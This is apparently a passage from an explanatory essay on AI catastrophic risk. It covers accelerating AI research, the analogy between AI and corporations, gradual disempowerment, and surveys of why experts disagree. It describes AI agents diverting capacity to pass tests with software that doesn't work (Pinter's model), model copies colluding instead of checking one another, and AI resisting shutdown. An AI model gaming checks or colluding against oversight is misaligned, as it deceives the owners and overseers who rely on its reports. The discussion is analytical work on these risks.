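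An explosion would also have to keep speeding up. If the pace of progress doubled once and then held steady, it would be 1, 2, 2 and 2 in successive years. In an explosion it might be 1, 2, 4 and 8. METR compared only two periods, so its comparison can't distinguish these patterns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, but argues that the company's unreleased models don't. If so, the next year of measurements should be much more informative than the last.

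People also still do much of the research, so research effort doesn't yet grow in proportion to AI's capability. Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains so far are too small to start an explosion, but newer systems are probably getting close. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to prevent further acceleration over the next year. But The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

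Even several years of rising growth rates wouldn't prove that the model's most extreme prediction, infinite capability, was coming true. In Ord's example, a system grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This is faster than exponential growth, but if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability never becomes infinite. A slow start wouldn't rule out an explosion either, since growth could speed up later.

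For regulators, the size of the speed-up may matter more than whether it is still increasing. Ord points out that a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. Even if progress only doubled in speed, a safeguard that takes three years to set up would arrive after six years' worth of progress at the old pace.

Companies could respond sooner by deciding in advance what level of capability will trigger extra precautions, but they have to notice when their models reach it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review in November, almost four months later.

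## What keeps institutions in check, and whether it would hold for AI

People have lived for centuries alongside organisations that are more capable than any one person and often have goals that differ from people's. These organisations have done terrible harm, but humanity has survived them and still mostly controls them. Grace thinks this is a problem for the argument about AI, because the argument seems to apply just as well to companies.

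### An argument that proves too much

Grace criticises the argument that highly capable AI systems will probably pursue goals, that these goals will probably be very bad for people, and that the systems will therefore probably take control of the future. She applies the same argument to corporations. Companies pursue goals because doing so is useful to their owners. Nobody knows how to give a company a goal that covers everything people care about, and a company that pursued only revenue might do well for years before it had enough power to harm everyone else. Companies also have far more ability and money than any individual. By the same reasoning, then, companies will probably destroy humanity or take control from it, which hardly anyone believes.

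An argument that proves too much in this way must be flawed, but its original conclusion could still be true. Someone who says "this mushroom is white, so it must be poisonous" is reasoning badly, even if the mushroom turns out to be a destroying angel, which is deadly.

Grace mentions that companies might be safer than AI because the people in them can partly rein them in, because they aren't clever enough, or because they don't pursue any goal consistently. She says that anyone who relies on such a reason has to add it to the argument. To answer her, we need to find something that restrains companies and that AI would lack. Many differences, such as AI systems running on electricity or companies having shareholders, don't qualify because they don't explain why no company has destroyed the world.

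*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a short reply to Grace, argues that her example of corporations is too reassuring. Governments are the most powerful human organisations, and their record is much worse. The Chinese government's Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people around 1960. Governments have also built thousands of nuclear weapons and apparently come close to using them several times. The reply adds that some companies might keep nuclear weapons too if governments allowed it. Companies may therefore look safe partly because governments, which are more powerful, restrain them.

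Surviving so far doesn't show that the risk was tiny. If the chance of nuclear war had been 0.5% every year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without such a war would still have been about two in three. But even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so the record is still some evidence that large organisations rarely cause extinction.

### Why companies haven't taken over

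A company needs its employees to cooperate, and they have to live in the same world as everyone else. No board would vote for a plan that killed its members and their families, however profitable. The law can also punish employees personally. A manager who ordered the murder of a rival's chief executive would risk prison, while most of the profit would go to the shareholders.

This is a good explanation of why companies don't try to kill everyone. The check works less well against slow harm, as tobacco and leaded petrol showed, because employees can tell themselves that the harm is uncertain or somebody else's responsibility.

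Developers train AI systems to refuse some requests too, but copies of one model will tend to make the same decision. Suppose a criminal plan involves 100 people, each with an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 99.4%. If 100 copies of a model do the work instead, and they all decide alike, the chance is 5%. Real employees' decisions aren't fully independent either, or the tobacco companies could not have kept their secrets for so long. But employees differ from one another much more than copies do.

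Companies also work at about the same speed as the regulators and courts that restrain them. Machines can act much faster. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, began making unwanted trades. By the time staff stopped it about 45 minutes later, the firm had lost around $440 million. Stock exchanges guard against such accidents partly by pausing trading automatically when a price moves too far. So one machine can check another at the same speed, but somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as going wrong. That is fairly easy for a share price and much harder for an AI system doing scientific research.

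Rivals of about equal ability also restrain a company, as do suppliers, unions and governments. AI systems have rivals too, and in November 2026 the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly level on Epoch AI's index. But if progress became ten times as fast, a two-month lead would equal 20 months of progress at today's pace. Rivalry also doesn't always help the public, as in the example of the firms on the river, where competition made all of them pollute.

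AI systems might also work together instead of keeping one another in check. Human plotters often betray one another, but copies of the same model might cooperate more easily, since each would know roughly how the others think.

Companies can't copy their best employees. To grow, they have to hire strangers, who need training and have their own aims. Companies also rarely improve how they make decisions. For example, few run internal betting markets on whether their projects will finish on time, perhaps because the forecasts might embarrass confident managers. A developer, by contrast, can copy an AI model exactly, including its flaws. AI can also help improve AI, and Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research.

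The need for willing employees seems the most important of these restraints, because it would stop a company from attempting a massacre even if it had no rivals. Speed, copying and self-improvement matter mainly because they affect how long everyone else has to respond. Together these differences answer Grace's objection, but only for AI systems that act without much human help and become numerous or improve quickly. They give no reason to fear a chatbot that drafts letters for someone who reads them before sending.

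Companies that replace their staff with AI are a reason to worry, because they no longer have employees who might refuse orders and they can start to act at machine speed. If most companies and governments did this, the reassuring record of institutions staffed by humans would be a poor guide to how the new ones would behave.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future in this way without any AI system trying to seize power. Their argument has six claims:

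1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, and partly because these systems can't work without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
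5. Trouble in one system can spread to the others. For example, a company can spend its profits on changing the law, and then make larger profits under the new law.
6. If all the systems drift far enough, people will no longer be able to influence anything important, and may not even be able to feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The second claim is the most important. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of America's gross domestic product (GDP), and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. The two figures overlap, because people spend most of what they earn. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, thousands of strangers help bring someone a cup of coffee because that person can pay, and most people can pay because somebody needs their work.

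The table shows how being needed protects people in other ways, and how AI could change this.

| What institutions need | How this protects people | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | They can strike or leave | Employers could use AI instead |
| Taxpayers | Governments gain from healthy, educated citizens | Taxes could come mostly from AI companies' profits |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders | Machines could do the watching and fighting |
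| People to spread ideas | Ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out | AI systems could go on spreading them |

The power to refuse orders has mattered in practice. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within days. Ideas also need followers who survive. The Shakers, an American religious group, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and now have only a handful, largely because they don't have children.

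But being needed doesn't ensure good treatment. Slave owners needed their slaves' labour and treated them appallingly. People also don't always suffer when nobody needs their work. Pensioners in rich democracies mostly live fairly well, because they have savings and votes, and because younger people care about them. Their example suggests that Kulveit and colleagues put too much weight on labour. But pensioners have always lived in societies where most other adults work, so we can't tell how well they would be protected if nobody worked.

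*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two ways things could go wrong. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Markets can leave people without necessities even without AI. Ireland kept exporting grain during the famine of the 1840s because starving people couldn't afford to buy it.

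People would presumably notice some of this happening, but Kulveit and colleagues think they might still fail to stop it, because any company that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't, and any country that did so would fall behind its rivals. Solving one problem could also make another worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people who lost their jobs wouldn't starve, but they would depend on the government for their living when it no longer needed their taxes.

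### Would people still own everything?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, finds the economic part of this unconvincing. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that people may stop earning wages, but he argues that humans would by default still own the computers, factories and land. If AI systems earned nothing, all the income in the economy would go to people.

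Davidson thinks AI systems might save very little even if they were paid. Suppose a copy of an AI system costs $1 an hour to run and earns $2. People will make more copies because they are profitable, and competition will push their pay down towards $1. If this didn't happen, governments could tax AI incomes at more than 50% and give the money to people. One reply was that some companies make large profits despite competition because they have advantages of scale. Davidson agreed that AI wages might stay somewhat above running costs.

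People could then be very rich on average, but most own little. The poorer half of Americans receive about 13% of the country's pre-tax income and own about 2.5% of its wealth. If wages vanished and they received only 2.5% of all income, the economy would have to grow more than fivefold for them to be as well off as they are now. Even then, their share of income would be less than a fifth of what it is today.

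The gap might keep growing. Trammell explains in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that large fortunes tend to earn higher returns than small ones, partly because their owners can hire better managers and invest in more things. If a large fortune earns 10% a year and a small one earns 6%, the large one will grow about three times as much over 30 years. This has limited effects when most income comes from work, but it would matter far more if nearly all income came from capital.

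Very rapid growth could still end poverty. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes a scenario in which American billionaires give 1% of their wealth to people in other countries. Once their wealth had doubled 16 times, that 1% would be enough to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. The 16 doublings would take a little over five years if wealth doubled every four months, but about 375 years at a more normal growth rate of 3% a year.

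Davidson thinks a few people holding extreme power is much more likely than everyone losing it. Perhaps dozens of people run the leading AI companies and the most important governments. If their AI systems were honest and did as they were told, these people would know they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power even though AI systems do what people want is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

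Kulveit replied in the comments that ownership may be less secure than it looks. Property rights and taxes both depend on the state, so relying on them makes it even more important that the state keeps serving people's interests. Davidson objected that the state is already essential. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf said that wages give people a fallback, since a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may not be able to. This seems right, and is a good reason to worry about an economy in which everyone is in the pensioner's position.

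It may also be hard to invest in the right things. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) argues that people could live off the work of AI, but that this won't happen by default in a competitive economy, even if they own everything at the start. The person who answered Davidson on Kulveit's behalf said, as an example, that most Americans and Canadians then had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. But the law would presumably keep most AI systems from buying them too, so the example better supports Davidson's prediction that wealth will go to a few people than the idea that it will go to machines.

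*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* quotes Beren's comparison of people in such an economy to the landowning aristocrats who dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution. British aristocrats owned much of the country when industry began to grow, but they gradually lost control of it. A reader replied to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that the aristocracy was never a single group with a single interest. Many landowners did well out of coal and railways, for example. Some of their descendants are still extremely rich, though the House of Lords lost its power to block budgets in 1911. The comparison therefore suggests that owners can keep their money long after losing most of their power.

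Kulveit's own example was the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. AI-run institutions might likewise go on acting in people's names while people have almost no say in what they do. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and an invasion drove out James II in 1688. If AI took power in a similar way, the change would look more like a sudden takeover than a gradual one.

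Davidson also argues that gradual problems are easier to deal with, because people can study them as they develop. This is true as long as the people losing out still have enough power to act. Leaders might also give up control knowingly. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that some people would happily accept a deal that made them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then gave everything to their AI systems.

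Davidson has the better argument about the people at the top, who have both the means and a strong reason to keep control of AI that obeys them. Everyone else, if left without jobs, savings or political influence, would be in much the same position whether a few people ran the world or no people did, though the few might treat them kindly.

### Would markets restrain misaligned AI?

Davidson's argument depends on AI systems investing and working for their owners. If the systems partly pursue other goals, the owners might be rich on paper but get little of what they want. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, published in November 2026, Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, studies how far market prices would prevent this.

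In the basic version of the model, each firm has a fixed amount of AI capacity, *A*, and an AI agent that decides how to use it. The agent puts *a* into useful work and diverts the rest, *b*, to raising a proxy score, for instance by writing software that passes performance tests but doesn't work. The owner knows the agent has an incentive to do this but can't stop it. After the agent has decided, the firm hires workers.

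The agent cares about both the firm's profit and the proxy score. It chooses *b* to maximise

*m* × Π(*A* − *b*) + ψ log(1 + *b*/*b*₀),

where Π is profit and *m* is the share of it that the firm expects to keep after any disaster. The number ψ measures how much the agent cares about the score. Each extra unit of diversion adds less to the score than the last, and *b*₀ determines how quickly this happens. If the agent diverts anything at all, the best choice satisfies the first-order condition

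*m* × Π′(*a*) = ψ/(*b*₀ + *b*),

where Π′(*a*) is the extra profit from one more unit of useful AI work. In words, the agent diverts capacity until the next unit would add as much to expected profit as it would to the score.

Prices discourage agents from diverting AI capacity from useful work because AI and workers are more productive together. If agents throughout the economy divert more capacity, firms have less use for workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, so agents have more reason to do it. Agents limit diversion without intending to, just as people in Hayek's example saved tin without intending to.

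Pinter then adds a shared risk. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the more likely a disaster that affects everybody, such as a failure in computer systems that many firms use. If total diversion is *X*, the chance of a disaster is *q* = 1 − e^(−ξ*X*), where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. The disaster leaves people with a fraction ρ of their income, so *m* = 1 − (1 − ρ)*q*. The disaster reduces profits but not the agent's score, because the agent has already passed its tests. So as a disaster becomes more likely, useful work becomes less attractive to the agent, while diversion stays as attractive as before.

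This can produce a vicious circle. In one of Pinter's examples, a disaster destroys 99% of income. The table applies his formulas to that example to show how much one more unit of each activity is worth to an agent, depending on how much capacity all the agents divert.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Value of useful work | Value of diversion | What agents do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
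| 0% | 0% | 0.200 | 0.230 | Divert more |
| 3% | 14% | 0.177 | 0.177 | Stay there |
| 15% | 53% | 0.109 | 0.092 | Divert less |
| 35% | 83% | 0.051 | 0.051 | Stay there, but only just |
| 60% | 95% | 0.025 | 0.033 | Divert more |
| 87% | 99% | 0.024 | 0.024 | Stay there |

An equilibrium is a state in which nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. This economy has three, at diversion levels of 3%, 35% and 87%. Small changes from 3% or 87% tend to correct themselves, but a small change from 35% makes agents want to move further in the same direction. The same economy could therefore end up at either 3% or 87%. People's expected income at 3% is about 86% of what it would be with no diversion and no risk, compared with about 1.5% at 87%.

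A bank run works in much the same way. Depositors leave their money in a sound bank if they expect others to, and rush to withdraw it if they expect a rush. In the model, an agent that expects a lot of diversion also expects a disaster, so it sees little point in working for profits that will probably disappear.

The vicious circle wouldn't exist if a disaster reduced the agent's score by the same proportion as the firm's profits. This suggests that firms could reduce the danger by judging an agent's work months later, after seeing whether the software proved reliable. But they would have to wait longer for results, and an impatient firm might choose not to.

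### Numbers from chatbots

The figures in that example only show what is possible. Pinter asked four language models for more plausible ones, using one each from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families. Each model gave three responses about an imaginary British economy of 10,000 identical software firms over one year. Pinter mainly asked how strongly the agents would care about the proxy score, how likely a disaster would be if they diverted 10% of their capacity, and how much income would remain afterwards.

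The models' central estimates put the chance of a disaster at 0.5% to 2.5% when agents divert 10% of capacity, and the share of income that would survive it at 80 to 90%. With these numbers, the economy has only one equilibrium, in which agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and the chance of a disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%. The vicious circle hardly matters, since it raises diversion by at most about 0.13 percentage points.

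This is weak evidence that the danger is small. The low diversion comes almost directly from the chatbots' answers, as Pinter acknowledges, and four chatbots trained on much of the same text don't amount to twelve independent experts. Some also took diversion to mean cheating on tests within a firm, while others included interference with systems that many firms share. Two of the chatbots' more pessimistic scenarios had disaster probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Pinter also found a combination of values within one response's ranges that produced three equilibria, though the chatbot hadn't suggested that combination.

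Other results depend less on the exact numbers. In the version with one industry and a single good equilibrium, firms buy too much AI. Each firm ignores how its purchases affect wages and the shared risk, so everyone would gain if all firms bought slightly less. With two industries, the opposite can happen. If makers of electronic devices expand, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which gives agents at software firms more reason to do useful work. A tax on AI capacity could therefore help in one industry and harm in another.

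Pinter also lets firms pay for checks that make cheating less rewarding, such as tests the agent can't see in advance. Everyone gains if all firms move a little more money from AI capacity to checking than they would choose to on their own. But if firms check more without buying less AI, the result is unclear, because useful work expands, wages rise and the restraint from prices weakens.

The model assumes that people own every firm and receive all the income, an arrangement that Kulveit and his co-authors doubt will last. The model also shows how owners and workers could fare differently. In one example, AI takes over some of the work people used to do, and labour's share of income falls from 65% to 55%. Output rises by about 5%. AI agents serve their owners better, with diversion falling from 11% of capacity to 7%, because useful AI work has become more valuable. But wages fall by 11%,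 which leaves people who live on them worse off.

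## What studies show about why people disagree

Well-informed people draw very different conclusions about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey by Field (2025), gives two extremes. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun puts it below 1%. Both are career computer scientists, so the gap must come from something other than basic technical knowledge.

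### Where the arguments part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the Lex Fridman podcast to find the source of such disagreements. The host interviews scientists and entrepreneurs for two or three hours at a time. They released the study in 2025 and revised it in September 2026. It now covers nearly 500 episodes from 2018 to 2026.

Koçak and colleagues used language models to summarise what each guest said about the effects of AI, then to break each argument into a conclusion and its premises. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different guest, and the models classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory.

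The models then looked for clashing premises. They counted a clash as a root disagreement if it didn't depend on any other clash between the same two arguments. The table compares these root disagreements with the premises that guests used.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
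| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions | about 4% | about 5% |

Guests talked most about current facts, but they largely accepted one another's facts. They disagreed much more about what those facts would lead to. Values mattered little, presumably because hardly anyone favours human extinction.

LeCun and Yampolskiy had three root disagreements, all about step 4, whether human checks would work. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for engineers to add safeguards along the way, and he thinks good AI systems could stop rogue ones. He also says that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep modifying themselves, and says that people get no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

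Other guests disagreed about earlier steps. The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that have no place for humans. This was only a small part of the pessimists' case, so refuting it would leave most of their arguments unanswered. Among the optimists, 10 said there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, and others said that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it.

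Koçak and colleagues found a different pattern for AI companions, where guests often disagreed about what counts as a real relationship. But the sample was too small to show that values and definitions mattered more on that topic.

One host chose all the guests, and they may not say in public everything they believe. For 76% of conclusions, the models also had to supply at least one premise that the guest never stated, and values were the premises that guests most often left out. If the models tended to fill in values that everyone shares, they would have missed some real conflicts.

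Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. However, they compared the arguments with summaries that language models had written, and they didn't check the later step in which the models sorted disagreements into types. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that people disagree more about causes and forecasts than about facts.

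### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, came to a similar conclusion by a very different method. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023 and asked them to find out why they disagreed.

Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The worried participants were experts recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, participants in both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31. The table shows each group's median answers.

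| Question | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 of AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

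The two groups hardly converged, and the debate may not have caused even the small change in the worried group. Six of its members lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to the danger after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Misunderstanding wasn't the main problem, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Nor did the sceptics think that AI would remain less capable than people. Rosenberg and colleagues identified four main disagreements, which correspond closely to the four steps of the argument:

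- how long AI will take to far exceed humans in every relevant area
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would be difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, and there is a 20% chance that some research programme succeeds. If success would lower their estimate to 6.2% and failure would raise it to 29.7%, whether the programme succeeds is a fairly good crux for them. Their present estimate is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each outcome is: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

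One of the most useful questions for reducing disagreement between the groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But participants' answers implied that settling it would shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The groups mostly cared about different evidence. The worried participants wanted to know how alignment research would go, while the sceptics wanted to know whether new lethal technologies would appear or AI systems would seek power in harmful ways. The sceptics made their forecasts three years before AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests, so some might give higher estimates now.

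The project had only 22 participants, and the institute chose them because they disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap doesn't show how far apart experts in general are. The participants' reluctance to change their minds isn't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers about joint projects with their intellectual opponents, and only about 34% clearly reported that somebody had changed their beliefs.

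*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares predictions by superforecasters and subject experts in an earlier tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether people who forecast well over a few years have different views about existential risk.

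### What experts say when asked

Surveys of experts give very different results depending on the question. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and the median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, refused to take part because he thought many questions were written from the perspective of people who expect doom. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four wordings gave similar answers, with a median of 5% for three and 10% for the other. This is a good reply to the worry about wording, but it doesn't show how people like Dietterich would have answered.

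In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked 4,260 researchers to name their biggest worry about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology. But someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction could still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. The researchers also answered in the summer of 2024, although the paper was published in 2026.

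Survey results depend on who answers as well as on the questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers. People who go to an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* makes a similar point about the leaders, since people who think powerful AI is very far away have less reason to go into AI safety.

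Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a more careful survey from May and June 2026. For each of two scenarios, experts estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's people within five years. In one scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the other it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

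| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Faster progress raises the median estimate for 2100 fivefold, but the two groups in the 2023 project ended with estimates about 170-fold apart. Different expectations about the pace of progress therefore probably explain only part of such gaps.

Experts and superforecasters agree much more about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

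A survey of 272 experts by the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech sounds more alarming. The university's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports that the experts thought 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. With practical precautions, the number fell to five. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy and civil rights, so a cyberattack that caused over $100 billion in losses would count.

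This is hard to turn into one overall figure. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they were 18 descriptions of the same few events, the chance could be little more than 10%.

### What the public thinks

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival. That month, a poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

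People can be concerned about something without thinking it is likely. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about an event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, they gave it a 35% chance of happening by 2050, well below the experts' figure.

Concern has also started to follow political lines. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried that AI could end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the figure has since risen to 61% among liberals but is 44% among conservatives. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI, so the advances alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried. Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements about causes and forecasts could become conflicts of identity, which new evidence would do less to resolve.

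### Explanations with some evidence

Field suspected that many experts doubt the danger because they don't know the arguments. He asked 111 people, mostly academic AI researchers, how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, while 63% had only heard of it or didn't know it at all. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which understates what they knew.) 33% said the same even of the alignment problem, the most basic idea on the list.

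People who knew more tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and some of those surveyed did safety research for a living, so this doesn't show that learning the arguments makes people worry. The link was also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Field also gave people a short text to read, which for most was a warning about AI or technology in general, and their views barely changed. The sceptics in the 2023 project stayed sceptical after 80 hours, so ignorance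 doesn't explain the doubts of people who have studied the question, though it may explain some casual dismissals.

Professional interest may also explain some of the disagreement. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) compares AI researchers to the tobacco companies and quotes the novelist Upton Sinclair, who said it was hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depended on his not understanding it. Some evidence supports this explanation. Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests from industry were less likely to be pessimistic, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much.

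But people who think AI is dangerous may avoid working for AI companies, which would produce the same pattern even if working there didn't affect anyone's judgment. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also found a difference in the opposite direction. In interviews with 25 leading researchers, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. Safety researchers have a professional interest too, since their funding depends on people taking the danger seriously.

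Some people distrust long arguments. Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, objects that doomsday scenarios involve many "if-then" steps and that the failure of any one of them would prevent the disaster. The sceptics studied by Rosenberg and colleagues also tended to doubt that arguments with several steps were useful for forecasting. They started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the worried group started from the fact that the arrival of humans drove many large mammals to extinction.

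It is sensible to distrust long arguments, but the same distrust should apply to both sides. Across all the AI risks that Koçak and colleagues studied, pessimistic conclusions relied on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. LeCun's argument that people can manage the danger also has many steps, and some of them could fail.

### Explanations that are mostly guesses

Many people think the danger sounds like science fiction. One researcher who answered O'Donovan's survey specified that they weren't worried about anything like HAL 9000 or Skynet, the murderous computers in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films. This shows that some experts make the connection, but not that the connection causes their doubt. None of these studies tested that by giving two groups the same argument with a reference to *Terminator* in only one version. Films might also make people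 more worried by making the danger easier to imagine.

Another guess is that some people doubt the argument because they dislike the idea of losing their special place in the world. In 1950 Turing suggested that this feeling was likely to be strongest among intellectuals, because they value the power of thinking more than other people do. The risk researcher Seth Baum, whom Yampolskiy quotes, thinks superintelligence could threaten people's sense of self-worth. This might explain some people's doubts, but it doesn't fit the sceptics in the 2023 project, who gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at most kinds of thinking by 2100.

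Sceptics have their own explanations of why others believe in the danger. Maciej Cegłowski gave his talk on superintelligence the subtitle "The Idea That Eats Smart People". He thought the idea flattered clever people, because it makes intelligence the most powerful thing in the world and lets programmers imagine that they might save humanity. He compared it to a religion in which people build their own god, and to string theory, because it was fun to think about and impossible to test. The comparison to string theory is weaker now, because researchers can test whether AI systems resist being replaced or break out of their restrictions.

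Turing and Cegłowski both start from the high value that clever people place on intelligence. Turing uses it to explain why they reject the idea of superior machines, and Cegłowski to explain why the idea attracts them. Without measurements, we can't tell which effect is larger, or whether either is large enough to matter.

Both sides also appeal to commercial motives. Yampolskiy thinks AI companies have an interest in denying the danger, because admitting it would invite regulation. An editorial in the journal *Nature* claimed that talk of an all-powerful machine helps these companies attract investment and weakens the case for regulating them. *Big bang, low bar* replies that those raising the alarm include leading scientists such as Stuart Russell, and that *Nature* didn't have the expertise to dismiss them so confidently. It adds that very little evidence should be enough to take a possible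 catastrophe seriously.

### Why the origin of a belief doesn't settle its truth

Even a proven explanation of why people hold a belief wouldn't show that the belief was false. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. A dream is poor evidence for a chemical structure, but later experiments showed that benzene is a ring. Similarly, AI could still be dangerous if every worried person had got the idea from *Terminator*, or safe if every doubter worked for an AI company.

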